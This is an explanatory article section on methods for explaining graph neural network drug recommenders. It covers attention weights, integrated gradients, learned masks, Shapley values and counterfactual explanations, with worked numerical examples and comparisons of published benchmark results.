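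Other recommenders don't use synergies. *Medication Recommendation via Dual Molecular Modalities and Multi-Step Enhancement* (2024), like SafeDrug, uses only a yes-or-no table of risky pairs. This avoids presenting a pair of statins as beneficial, but it treats mild and deadly interactions alike. HEM-Med, the 2026 model that penalizes each interacting pair according to its severity, comes closer to a display that a doctor could rely on, because the penalties shown to her would be the same numbers that determine which drugs stay on the list in the model's last step.

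## How can a drug's score be traced back to its neighbours?

DSSDDI's drawing fails as an explanation because the program that makes it never runs the recommender. Attribution methods run the trained graph neural network and calculate how much each edge or neighbour contributed to one of its scores. Researchers developed most of these methods on molecules, citation networks and artificial graphs, so using them on a drug recommender takes some adapting. Different methods also give different answers, even for a sum simple enough to do mentally.

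### A score with three neighbours

Suppose a candidate drug V has three neighbours, A, B and C. For a certain patient, V would score 1.0 on its own vector alone. The messages from its neighbours, converted into points of score for this patient, are +0.6 from A, −0.9 from B and 0 from C. The model averages them and adds the result to the base score:

$$s = 1.0 + \frac{0.6 - 0.9 + 0}{3} = 0.9$$

A therefore contributed +0.2, B −0.3 and C nothing. The contributions add up to −0.1, the difference between V's score and its base score.

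Most methods find such contributions by weakening edges or switching them off. One can write this with a switch $w$ for each edge, which is 1 when the edge is fully on and 0 when it is off:

$$s = 1.0 + \frac{0.6\,w_A - 0.9\,w_B + 0\,w_C}{3}$$

Switching off A while still dividing by three gives a score of 0.7, so A contributes +0.2, as it should. Deleting A from the graph instead leaves the model only two messages to average, so V scores 0.55 and A seems to contribute +0.35. Deleting C lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.85, even though C's message is 0, because the other two messages are no longer averaged with a zero. Both procedures are legitimate, so an attribution is hard to interpret without knowing which one produced it. The calculations below keep dividing by three.

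### Attention weights

Some graph networks replace the plain average with a weighted one. The weights, called attention, add up to 1, and each depends on the vectors of the drug and one neighbour. The simplest way to explain a drug's score is to show these weights.

A plain average is the same as giving each of V's three neighbours an attention weight of one third, so a display of those weights would show three equally thick lines. It would not show that C contributed nothing or that A and B pushed the score in opposite directions. A neighbour's contribution is its weight multiplied by its message, and the display leaves out the message. For example, a weight of 0.05 on a message of 10 moves the score more than a weight of 0.9 on a message of 0.1.

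Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, encountered this with a language model that works out who did what to whom in a sentence. The model multiplies each message by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that resembles an attention weight. When they dropped the messages with unusually low gates, 42% of the total, the model's performance fell by 16%. When they used their own method, described below, to drop a different set, more than 80% of the total, performance fell by less than 1%.

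Attention has a further drawback in a recommender. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) points out that attention weights on a graph stay the same whichever prediction is being explained. If all patients share one interaction graph, each edge has the same weight for all of them, even if its effect on the score differs between patients, as with the edge between ibuprofen and lithium.

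In a network with several layers, each edge has several weights, and researchers have usually just averaged them. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, propose a better rule called GAtt, which multiplies the weights along each path to the node in question and then adds up the paths. In their example, an edge has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second. The information from the first layer still has to pass through the second, where it gets a weight of 0.25, so the edge scores

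$$0.25 + 0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.475$$

whereas averaging the two weights would give 0.575.

Shin and colleagues then weakened edges one at a time and measured how far the model's confidence dropped. In a two-layer network trained on a standard set of scientific papers, the drop correlated at 0.85 with GAtt's scores and 0.18 with averaged attention, but in a later version of the same type of network, the correlations were only 0.10 and 0.01. So GAtt makes much better use of attention in some networks, but attention can still be a poor guide in others. GAtt needs almost no extra computation because the model has already calculated the weights, but it also leaves out the content of the messages, so for V it would still give A, B and C a third each.

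### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast the score changes per small change in a switch. Turning A's switch from 1 to 0.99 lowers V's score by 0.002, so its gradient is +0.2. The gradients for B and C are −0.3 and 0. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all edges and takes about as much computation as running the model once more.

Because V's score is a simple sum, its gradients equal the true contributions. Some older methods discard some of this information. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023) describes one that squares the gradients, which would give 0.04 for A and 0.09 for B and remove their signs. Another, guided backpropagation, sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network. This would remove B from the explanation, although a doctor wondering why V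 isn't higher on the list would most want to know about B.

Gradients can also be badly wrong when a network squashes its output. Suppose A's message had raised a score from 0 to 6, and the model squashed scores into probabilities. A would have raised the probability from 0.50 to 0.998, but the gradient for A's edge would be only about 0.015 because the curve is almost flat at that point.

Integrated gradients, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), solve this by averaging the gradient over the whole way from a baseline to the actual input. If the baseline is the graph with all edges off, the method turns every switch up together from 0 to 1:

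$$\phi_i = (w_i - w_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s\big(w' + \alpha(w - w')\big)}{\partial w_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $w'$ is the baseline, $w$ is the actual setting of the switches, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way from $w'$ to $w$. The attributions always add up to the difference between the score and the baseline score, a property called completeness. For V, the attributions are again +0.2, −0.3 and 0. For the flattened example, the method recovers the full rise of 0.50.

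A computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at a number of points. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 20 to 300 points are enough to come within 5%, so each candidate drug needs that many forward and backward passes. It also describes the choice of baseline as an open question. For a recommender, the baseline could switch off all the edges, or only the edges to drugs the patient takes. With the second baseline, only those of V's neighbours that the patient takes would receive attributions.

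Integrated gradients is appealing partly because it obeys certain axioms, or rules that any fair attribution should obey. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers had found counterexamples to the original claim that only this method obeys them. The paper gives four sets of axioms that do single it out within a class of methods. One set includes the rule that an input with no effect gets zero, as C does. The axioms assume a given baseline, so they don't help with choosing one.

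*A Polynomial Architecture—Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann—Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents APEX, a network that avoids the approximation error by using only operations such as sums and squares. (Aumann–Shapley attribution is the older, general theory behind integrated gradients.) With $L$ such layers, the score is a polynomial of degree at most $2^L$ in the inputs, and its gradient along the path has degree at most $2^L - 1$. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a classical integration rule, integrates this gradient exactly using $2^{L-1}$ points, so a three-layer network needs four.

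This is elegant, but one would have to rebuild and retrain existing recommenders to use it, because they contain other operations, including the squashing functions behind most attention weights. It also removes only a fairly small error. If the baseline is a poor choice, the attribution will still be misleading, even though APEX calculates it exactly.

A more practical difficulty is that gradient methods give nearly every part of the input some value. *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025), a benchmark for explanations of models of molecules, expects this because the output responds at least slightly to any part whose information can reach it. For a drug with thirty neighbours, somebody would have to decide how many of the thirty values to show a doctor.

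### Masks learned for a single case

GNNExplainer gives a short list directly, by searching for the few edges that are enough to produce the prediction. It starts with a partly open switch on every edge and runs the model. It then adjusts the switches to make the predicted outcome more likely while keeping as few edges as possible, and repeats this many times. In simplified form it minimizes

$$-\log P(\hat{y} \mid w) + \lambda \sum_i w_i$$

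where $\hat{y}$ is the model's original prediction, $w$ is the set of switches, and $\lambda$ is the price of keeping an edge. A further term pushes each switch towards 0 or 1. At the end, the method discards the edges with low values.

Suppose V's score of 0.9 means a probability of 0.71 that V belongs on the list, and that the model's prediction is "yes". Switching off B raises the probability to 0.77, so the search removes B. It also removes C, because keeping C adds a penalty and contributes nothing to the score. It keeps A if the penalty for keeping a neighbour is below about 0.05. The explanation is then that V is on the list because of A, which leaves out B, the neighbour with the largest effect. With a higher penalty, the search removes A as well, because V's base score alone gives a probability of 0.73, which is higher than the 0.71 with all its neighbours.

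A mask value therefore differs from a contribution. A value of 0.9 for A would mean that the search found A's edge worth keeping, not that A accounts for 90% of the score. Mask values also can't be negative.

The method also needs a new search for every prediction, so explaining a list of ten drugs for one patient takes ten searches, each with many runs of the model. Ying and colleagues extend it to predicted links by learning one mask for each end of the link, which would suit recommenders that predict links between patients and drugs.

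### Masks trained across many cases

Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, reduced the cost with PGExplainer. They train a small network once, on many predictions, to say which edges matter. For an edge between nodes $i$ and $j$, and a prediction about node $v$, it calculates

$$\omega_{ij} = \text{MLP}\big([z_i;\, z_j;\, z_v]\big)$$

where MLP stands for the small network, and the brackets mean that it receives the three vectors joined end to end. A high $\omega_{ij}$ means that the edge probably belongs in the explanation. A new prediction then needs no new search, and Luo and colleagues measured speeds up to 108 times those of GNNExplainer.

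PGExplainer's three inputs would all be drug vectors, which in many recommenders are the same for every patient. It would then give every patient the same explanation for V, so anyone who adapts it would have to add the patient's vector to the inputs.

GraphMask, the method of Schlichtkrull and colleagues, also trains across cases, but it puts a separate gate on each edge in each layer:

$$\tilde{m}_{uv} = z_{uv}\,m_{uv} + (1 - z_{uv})\,b$$

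Here $m_{uv}$ is the message from $u$ to $v$. The message passes if the gate $z_{uv}$ is 1. If the gate is 0, the network receives a learned baseline $b$ instead. The baseline allows for edges like C's, which can affect the average even if their messages don't. A small network sets each gate from the message and the vectors of the two nodes. Training sets as many gates to 0 as it can while keeping the model's output within a set tolerance.

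V shows why it is important to train GraphMask on many cases. If it trained on V alone, it could set the baseline to −0.1, the average of the three messages, and close all the gates. V would still score 0.9, and the method would mark all of its neighbours as irrelevant. Schlichtkrull and colleagues call this error hindsight bias, because a search that starts from the known prediction can find a way to reproduce it that the model never used. A baseline shared across thousands of drugs and patients can't be tuned to each of them.

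One test of explanation methods used a network that decides whether a small graph has more edges of one colour than of another. The network has to count both colours, so a correct explanation includes every edge of either colour. GNNExplainer found only 17% of those edges, because a single edge of the winning colour is enough to preserve the answer. GraphMask found 26% when trained on single cases and 100% when trained across cases, with almost no wrong edges. Integrated gradients found 94%, but about one in eight of the edges it picked was wrong.

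In a recommender, however, GraphMask's safeguard has a drawback, because its gates use only information that the network has when it sends the message. GAMENet passes messages over the interaction graph before it uses the patient's vector, so the gates would be the same for every patient. GAMENet's developers could use GraphMask to find interactions that the model hardly ever uses, but a doctor couldn't use it to find out which interactions affected V's score for her patient.

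### Shapley values and subgraph search

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint gain fairly among the players. Here the players are the neighbours. One lets them join V one at a time, notes how much each changes the score on joining, and averages over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|P|-|S|-1)!}{|P|!}\,\big[s(S \cup \{i\}) - s(S)\big]$$

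$P$ is the set of all neighbours, $S$ is the group that has already joined, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly that group comes before $i$. A adds 0.2 to V's score in all six orders, so its Shapley value is +0.2. B's value is −0.3 and C's is 0.

The number of model runs doubles with each additional neighbour, because the method has to run the model on every possible group of neighbours. A drug class in SafeDrug's interaction graph has about seven neighbours on average. A one-layer network would need 128 runs for such a class, which is easy, but about a million for a class with twenty neighbours. With two layers, the groups also include neighbours of neighbours, so the method has to use a random sample of groups instead.

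Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, introduce SubgraphX, which starts from the entire graph and removes nodes until a small connected piece is left. It uses Monte Carlo tree search to try many sequences of removals, returning more often to those that have led to high-scoring pieces. It scores each piece by its Shapley value, treating the piece as a single player. To save time, it ignores nodes too far away to exchange messages with the piece and samples groups at random.

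Suppose SubgraphX searches for the highest-valued piece containing only V and one neighbour, and V scores 0 if its own vector is missing. The piece with A has a value of 1.05, the piece with C 0.95 and the piece with B 0.80, so SubgraphX returns the piece with A. It ranks C, which had no effect on the score, above B, which had the largest effect, because it looks for pieces that raise the score. Finding the neighbour that lowered V's score would also require a search for the lowest value.

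### When one neighbour's effect depends on another

So far A and B have acted separately. In a real network, the effect of one message often depends on another. Suppose that A's message counts only if B is present:

$$s = 1.0 + \frac{0.6\,w_A w_B - 0.9\,w_B}{3}$$

V still scores 0.9 with all edges on. With B alone it scores 0.7, and with A alone it scores 1.0, as if A weren't there. The table compares the methods' results for the two versions.

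| Method | A and B act separately | A acts only with B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | A, B and C 0.33 each | A, B and C 0.33 each |
| Gradient, or switching off one edge at a time | A +0.2, B −0.3, C 0 | A +0.2, B −0.1, C 0 |
| Integrated gradients, Shapley values | A +0.2, B −0.3, C 0 | A +0.1, B −0.2, C 0 |
| GNNExplainer (low price per edge) | keeps A | keeps nothing |
| SubgraphX (one neighbour) | A | A |
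| Shapley interactions | A +0.2, B −0.3, pair 0 | A 0, B −0.3, pair +0.2 |

The neighbours now lower V's score by 0.1 in total, but switching off one edge at a time gives +0.2 for A and −0.1 for B, which add up to +0.1. Integrated gradients and Shapley values get the total right by splitting the joint effect of +0.2 equally between A and B. (APEX's exact rule needs only one point here, with the switches half on, where A's gradient is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.) But a doctor who reads "A +0.1" would expect A to raise V's score even without B, which it wouldn't. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* states that integrated gradients don't explain such interactions between inputs.

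The clearest report gives the pair a number of its own. One adds and subtracts the scores for the four combinations:

$$s(A,B) - s(A) - s(B) + s(\text{neither}) = 0.9 - 1.0 - 0.7 + 1.0 = +0.2$$

*Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) presents a way to calculate these joint effects exactly for pairs and larger groups. Two nodes in a graph network can act jointly only where their messages meet, so most groups in a large graph have no joint effect, which reduces the computation. The saving is probably smaller for a single candidate drug, since the messages of all its neighbours meet there. The output also grows quickly with the number of neighbours. A drug with seven neighbours has 21 pairs, and few doctors would read a list that long.

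Others remove several edges together. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, divide a graph into groups of nodes and measure how much the output changes when they remove a whole group. They keep the groups whose effect is larger than the average effect of a single edge. Their motivating case is the nitro group in a molecule, which has its effect only as a unit. For V, removing A and B together changes the score by the same amount in both versions of the example, so to tell whether they act jointly, one would also have to compare that change with the effects of removing each separately. The method also forms its groups from the pattern of connections in the graph, so A and B could end up in different groups even if the model uses them together. Chen and colleagues tested it only on classifying whole graphs.

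*FSX* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines two of the older ideas. It first weakens each message in turn and records how much the output changes, ignoring the direction. It then calculates a variant of the Shapley value within the small part of the graph covered by the messages with the largest effects. This avoids most of the computation that Shapley values require. But the first step weakens only one message at a time, so it can miss two neighbours that can substitute for each other. Weakening either one changes the output little as long as the other remains.

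### From edges to drugs

In a one-layer network, each neighbour has one edge to V, so the edge's attribution is also the neighbour's. With two layers, it is harder to attribute the score to individual drugs.

Suppose a drug D interacts with A but not with V. D sends a message to A in the first layer, and A passes part of it to V in the second. Suppose also that 0.2 of the +0.6 V receives from A comes from A's own vector and 0.4 comes from D. After the division by three, A's own information contributes about +0.07 to V's score and D's about +0.13.

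Switching off the edge between A and V lowers V's score by 0.20, and switching off the edge between D and A lowers it by 0.13. Adding the two would count D's information twice. Integrated gradients avoid this by splitting D's part between the two edges it travels along, which gives +0.13 to the edge from A to V and +0.07 to the edge from D to A. Crediting each edge to the drug that sends the message gives A +0.13 and D +0.07. Methods that attribute the score to the drugs' starting vectors, as APEX does, instead give A +0.07 and D +0.13. Both calculations are right, but the first measures how much the score depends on each recorded interaction, and the second measures how much it depends on what the model has learned about each drug.

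A doctor would probably find it clearest to see the routes: +0.07 from A directly, and +0.13 from D by way of A. Kakkad and colleagues describe an existing method, GNN-LRP, that scores such routes by working backwards from the output and dividing up the score layer by layer. The number of routes grows fast with their length. If every drug has seven neighbours, there are 49 routes of two steps and 343 of three. Some routes start at V, go to a neighbour and return, so part of what seems to come from A may be V's own vector.

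Methods that attribute the score to each of the many entries in a drug's vector usually add up these attributions to get one number per drug, which can also hide effects that cancel out. C's total of 0 could mean that C had no effect, or that one entry added 0.5 to the score and another subtracted 0.5.

### A positive attribution does not mean a helpful interaction

The sign of an attribution shows whether a neighbour raised or lowered the candidate's score, while the sign of an interaction shows whether two drugs help or harm when taken together. The two are easy to confuse, especially if a display uses red and green for both.

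A neighbouring drug can have a positive attribution even when its interaction is a recorded risk, because the model learns from prescriptions. Perindopril and indapamide, for example, are an established combination for high blood pressure, but an interaction database may also list the pair because blood pressure can fall too far. A model trained on many prescriptions that combine them may well raise perindopril's score because of the edge between them. Conversely, the attribution can be negative for a beneficial pair that doctors rarely prescribe together.

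The sign of an attribution can also change from patient to patient, as it did for ibuprofen and lithium, while the pharmacology stays the same. So a doctor who sees "B −0.3" beside V shouldn't conclude that B is dangerous with V, or that the model has learned that it is. She needs to see separately how B's edge moved the score and what the database records about taking the two drugs together. If the two conflict, that may be a reason to look harder at the suggestion.

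### What drug models use in practice

Attribution methods are most developed in drug models that don't use patient data. TxGNN, which ranks existing drugs for a disease, has an explanation module based on GraphMask. Allemailem, Almatroudi and Alnajim (2026), in *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology*, review it along with DDI-GCN, a model with built-in explanations that predicts drug-drug interactions. They warn that even an explanation faithful to the model may highlight a drug or protein mainly because it has many connections or has been heavily studied. Interaction graphs can have the same problem, since a much-studied drug such as warfarin tends to have more recorded interactions.

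*VINCENT* (Chuang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) explains predictions of synergy between two drugs. For each pair of atoms, one from each drug, the method multiplies attention weights by integrated gradients, so a pair counts only if both signals support it. It then groups the atoms into chemically sensible regions and repeatedly masks regions of the two drugs together to check that their joint effect is stable. For 25 drug pairs, it found 83% of the regions identified as important in the scientific literature, compared with 49–66% for other methods. This result measures agreement with pharmacology, so it tests plausibility. The method also discards negative values at the start, so it would miss a neighbour like B.

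Recommenders that rank drugs for individual patients seem to have made little use of any of this. Attention heatmaps are common, as Hashir and colleagues complained, and DSSDDI has its separate drawing. In GAMENet, the nearest thing to an explanation is the set of attention weights the model uses to mix the rows of its memory. These weights show which drugs' rows the model drew on for a patient, but not how the interaction edges shaped those rows.

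GAMENet uses its interaction graph when it scores drugs, so one could put a switch on every edge and calculate integrated gradients for a suggested drug. The computation is not much of an obstacle, since 50 points would take 50 forward and backward passes. The switches should cover the whole graph because edges between other drugs can also change the suggested drug's score.

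## Why did this drug rank above that one?

Attribution methods explain one drug's score at a time. But a doctor sees a ranked list, and a drug's place in it also depends on the other drugs' scores. A neighbour in the graph can raise a drug's score substantially without improving its rank.

### Attribution to the margin

Suppose the candidate drug V scores 0.9. Its rival W would score 1.05 from its own vector alone, and the message from W's only neighbour, A, adds 0.2, so W scores 1.25 and ranks above V. The margin, V's score minus W's, is −0.35.

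| | V | W | Margin (V − W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own vector | 1.00 | 1.05 | −0.05 |
| A | +0.20 | +0.20 | 0 |
| B | −0.30 | no edge | −0.30 |
| C | 0 | no edge | 0 |
| Total | 0.90 | 1.25 | −0.35 |

V ranks below W mostly because of B. A is the only neighbour that raises V's score, so it would come first in a list of reasons in V's favour. But it raises W's score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the margin between them.

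*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) quotes the philosopher Peter Lipton's rule that to explain why P happened rather than Q, one has to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q. For example, feathers and a beak don't explain why a bird is a crow rather than a magpie, because magpies have them too.

For gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values, the calculation is a subtraction:

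$$\phi_i(s_V - s_W) = \phi_i(s_V) - \phi_i(s_W)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the attribution to neighbour $i$, and $s_V$ and $s_W$ are the two drugs' scores. The equation holds because these methods are linear, meaning that the attributions for a difference equal the difference of the attributions, as long as both use the same baseline. With integrated gradients or Shapley values, the attributions for the margin add up to the margin minus its value at the baseline, here −0.35 − (−0.05) = −0.30. If the score is a dot product of the patient's vector $p$ and the drug's vector $z$, the margin is $p \cdot (z_V - z_W)$, so the drugs' vectors affect it only through their difference. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) uses the same property to explain why a classifier preferred one label to another.

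The subtraction should use raw scores. After the squashing function, A adds 4.3 percentage points to V's probability and 3.7 to W's, so A would seem to help V slightly more than W.

An attribution of zero to the margin can mean that a neighbour affects neither drug's score or that it affects both equally. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, avoid this ambiguity by showing the attribution to each score. In their image classifier, hound-like features raise the scores of both "beagle" and "English foxhound", so their effects partly cancel in the margin. Across 202 pairs of image classes, deleting the features with the largest margin attributions moved the margin more than deleting random ones. A display for doctors could likewise show "A: +0.2 for V, +0.2 for W".

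### A list has many rivals

A third drug, X, would score 1.4 on its own vector but loses 0.3 through an edge to B. It scores 1.1, so the order is W, X, V. V's margin to X is −0.2. The drugs' own vectors contribute −0.4, A contributes +0.2, and B contributes 0 because it lowers both scores equally. So B is the main reason that V ranks below W, but it doesn't affect V's ranking relative to X.

A list of ten drugs contains 45 such pairs, and no doctor will read 45 explanations. The system could let the doctor choose which drug to compare with the suggested one, since she is likely to have one in mind already, such as colchicine when the system suggests ibuprofen. It would be less useful to compare each drug only with the last one on the list, although that margin determines whether the drug is listed.

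Attributions can also explain the order of a whole list. In *RankingSHAP*, Heuss, de Rijke and Anand (2024) remove inputs for all the items at once, measure how much the order changes, and calculate Shapley values from the result. They note that there is no universal measure of this change. One they use is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs still in the original order minus the share that have swapped. *RankSHAP* (2024) instead uses a measure of how good the ranking is. In the example, switching off A, B or both for every drug puts X ahead of W. This swaps one of the three pairs, so tau falls from 1 to 1/3 in each case, and A and B each get a Shapley value of 1/3. V stays in third place throughout, so these values don't help a doctor who wants to know about V.

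### The smallest change that alters the list

B contributes −0.30 to the margin, but V would still rank below W without B, scoring 1.2 to W's 1.25. The doctor can't work this out from B's contribution alone. A counterfactual explanation addresses this kind of question directly by giving a smallest change to the input that would alter the ranking, such as the fewest edges whose removal pushes a drug out of the top-k list.

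Suppose the doctor sees only the top two drugs, W and X. X has one edge, to B, and deleting it would raise X's score. Deleting the edge between V and B is the smallest change that removes X from the list, because it raises V's score to 1.2, above X's 1.1. The counterfactual explanation for X's place is therefore an interaction between two other drugs, which a search limited to lowering X's score would miss.

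Ghazimatin, Balalau and colleagues (2019), in *PRINCE*, find such explanations for a recommender based on random walks. An imaginary walker starts at the user's node in a graph of users, products and reviews, follows edges at random, and now and then jumps back to the start. The more time the walker spends at a product, the higher its score. PRINCE considers removing only the user's own actions, such as a purchase or a rating. For each action $n$ it calculates

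$$d_n = w_n\,(r_{n,\text{rec}} - r_{n,\text{rival}})$$

where $w_n$ is the chance that the walker follows that action's edge, and the two $r$ values are the scores of the recommended product and a rival for a walk that starts at the other end of the edge. The recommended product stays ahead as long as the remaining $d_n$ add up to more than zero. In the paper's small example, a user has two actions with values of 0.095 and −0.022. Removing the first leaves −0.022, and the rival takes over.

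The $r$ values come from a graph without any of the user's actions, so removing actions doesn't change them. Removing the actions with the largest $d_n$ first therefore always gives the smallest set for that rival. PRINCE repeats this for each rival and keeps the smallest set overall. On Amazon data with five products considered, it removed 3.41 actions on average. Choosing actions only by their contribution to the recommended product's score took 4.62 removals, because some of those actions also supported the rival, as A does.

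Neural recommenders don't have such fixed contributions. *Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders* (Tran, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy, 2021) presents ACCENT, which estimates how the trained model would differ if one of the user's actions had been missing from the training data. It does this without retraining, using a statistical formula called an influence function. For each action, ACCENT subtracts the influence on the rival's score from the influence on the recommended item's score. It collects actions until these differences add up to more than the gap between the two items' scores.

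Tran and colleagues then checked these predictions by retraining the models without those actions. For one of their two film recommenders, the predicted replacement took first place in 82% of cases, with 2.8 removals on average. For the other, it did so in 57%, with 4.7 removals. Ranking actions only by their influence on the recommended film required 4.9 and 9.1 removals. ACCENT's main weakness is that its estimate assumes removing an action affects only a few of the model's parameters.

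In principle, a similar estimate could show, without retraining the model, how an interaction in SafeDrug's training penalty affected a score. But showing the result to a doctor would be risky with an error rate like the second recommender's. Liu, Zhang and colleagues also found that explainers of this type did worse when the recommendations were more accurate (*On the Relationship Between Counterfactual Explainer and Recommender*, 2022).

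### Masks that change the outcome

GNNExplainer looks for edges that are enough to keep a prediction, whereas CF-GNNExplainer, by Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2021), looks for edges whose removal changes it. CF-GNNExplainer adjusts the same kind of switches, starting with all edges on, but its loss favors a changed prediction and penalizes each deleted edge. At each step, it rounds the switches to on or off and runs the original model on the reduced graph. If the prediction has changed, the deleted edges are a valid counterfactual, and the method keeps the smallest such set it finds.

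Lucic and colleagues tested it on three artificial graphs in which a model has to recognize nodes that belong to a planted pattern. It changed the prediction for 61–93% of nodes by deleting an average of 1.5 to 2.4 edges. For nodes in the pattern, at least 94% of its explanations contained only edges from the pattern. On the densest graph, deleting the edges that GNNExplainer considered most important changed the prediction for at most 19% of nodes. This can happen because an edge can belong to a set that is enough for a prediction without being needed for it.

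GREASE, by Chen, Silvestri and colleagues (2022), adapts this to recommenders and looks for both kinds of edges. For the factual mask, it removes the edges of the user and the item, then restores as few as it can until the item is back in the top-k list. The restored edges are sufficient. For the counterfactual mask, it starts from the full graph and deletes as few edges as it can until the item drops out of the list. Chen and colleagues call the deleted edges necessary.

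Drug W shows why it helps to have both factual and counterfactual explanations. The list has two places, and the smallest deletion that pushes W out removes the edge between W and A and the edge between V and B. This leaves V at 1.2, X at 1.1 and W at 1.05. Deleting either edge alone would not push W out. Without its edge to A, W still scores 1.05, above V's 0.9, so the factual mask is empty and W's own vector is enough to keep it on the list. A doctor who saw only the counterfactual deletion might wrongly think that W owes its place to A. *A Reinforcement Learning Method to Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Session-based Recommendation* (2025) recommends combining the two approaches for a related reason: sufficient sets can contain redundant items, and necessary sets can miss important ones.

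GREASE works without access to the recommender's internals. It trains a surrogate, a small graph network that imitates the recommender's vectors in the neighbourhood of one user and one item, then uses the surrogate to search for edges. The published algorithm also checks the item's new rank on the surrogate, so an explanation can be correct for the surrogate but wrong for the recommender. In the experiments, the recommenders had three layers and the surrogates had two, so some of the recommenders' messages had no counterpart in the surrogates.

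Chen and colleagues report that, for one recommender trained on music data, GREASE pushed items out of the top ten in 89% of cases by deleting an average of 3.8 edges. Its factual masks succeeded in 69% of cases, with an average of 6.2 edges. A hospital that can run its own recommender doesn't need a surrogate model, because it can delete the edges and look at the new list.

### Eleven methods on the same test

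These results are hard to compare because they come from different data, recommenders and definitions of success. *From Top-1 to Top-K* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven methods under one protocol, with six recommenders and three data sets. The data sets are Amazon fashion purchases (about 7,000 user-item interactions), MovieLens film ratings (575,000) and Yahoo music ratings (366,000). Three of the recommenders use only the user's own history, and the other three are graph neural networks over all users and items. Each test used 500 users and lists of three or five items.

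At the item level, a method has to make one given item drop off the list, while at the list level it has to find a single set of changes that makes every item drop off.

Some methods give each past interaction a score without choosing a set to delete. For these, Nguyen and colleagues remove a user's interactions in ten equal steps, starting with the highest-scored, and record the share of steps at which the item is still on the list, which should be low if the method is good. They then repeat the test, starting with the lowest-scored interactions, and a good method gives a high share. They measure sparsity with the Gini index, which is high if a few interactions have most of the total score.

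For methods that name a set of changes, the measures are the share of items pushed off and the number of changes. At list level there is a further measure that gives more weight to the top places:

$$\text{PN-R} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{kept}} 1/\log_2(r_i + 1)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} 1/\log_2(j+1)}$$

The upper sum runs over the original items still on the list, and $r_i$ is an item's new rank. On a list of two, PN-R is 0.39 if a new item takes second place and 0.61 if it takes first.

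For a standard recommender based on user histories, LXR, which trains a network in advance to produce masks, was usually the best method. On lists of five, it pushed off 70% of items on Amazon, 76% on MovieLens and 65% on Yahoo, deleting an average of 1.9, 10.8 and 2.5 interactions respectively. ACCENT pushed off only 15–23%, but with one deletion or fewer, and PRINCE pushed off 11–26%. PRINCE's proof applies to random walks, which this recommender doesn't use. PRINCE and ACCENT were also built to replace the top item, which is easier than pushing an item off the list.

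LXR's lead depended on the recommender. A much simpler method called LIME-RS did far better than LXR on a recommender that generates recommendations by removing noise step by step. LIME-RS fits a linear model to the recommender's behaviour around a single user.

The methods for graph recommenders are closer to what a drug recommender would need. The table gives item-level results for lists of five, with LightGCN as the recommender. Each cell shows the share of items pushed off the list and the average number of edges changed.

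| Method | Amazon | MovieLens | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GREASE | 84%, 9 edges | 12%, 34 edges | 20%, 25 edges |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 31%, 0.8 edges | 22%, 2 edges | out of memory |
| CF² | 42%, 25 edges | 54%, 66,373 edges | 48%, 18,522 edges |
| CLEAR | 69%, 9 edges | out of memory | out of memory |
| UNR-Explainer | 48%, 2 edges | 13%, 1.2 edges | 21%, 1.7 edges |
| C2Explainer | 52%, 111 edges | 93%, 221,161 edges | out of memory |
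| C2Explainer, deletions only | 41%, 88 edges | 82%, 9,021 edges | out of memory |

No method was both reliable and brief on the larger data sets. C2Explainer pushed 93% of the MovieLens items off the recommendation list, but an explanation with 221,161 edges is too long for anyone to use. CF² and C2Explainer start with large sets of edges and try to shrink them, while CF-GNNExplainer and UNR-Explainer build up from small sets. GREASE was the best method on Amazon and the worst on MovieLens and Yahoo, so its published results were a poor guide to how it would do on other data sets.

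Most methods kept roughly the same order at list level, but CLEAR fell from 69% to 31% on Amazon. GREASE still pushed 80% of items off the list there, but it needed 85 edges. Nguyen and colleagues also limited the search to smaller parts of the graph. Keeping only the neighbourhoods of the user and the item hurt CF² and C2Explainer but made little difference to GREASE and CF-GNNExplainer. Keeping only the paths between user and item often worked less well than changing only the user's own interactions.

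GREASE's computing time rose from 7 seconds per explanation on Amazon to 98 on MovieLens and 349 on Yahoo. CF² took 28 minutes to produce one list-level explanation on Yahoo. Methods trained in advance produced explanations in milliseconds, but CLEAR ran out of memory during training on the two larger data sets.

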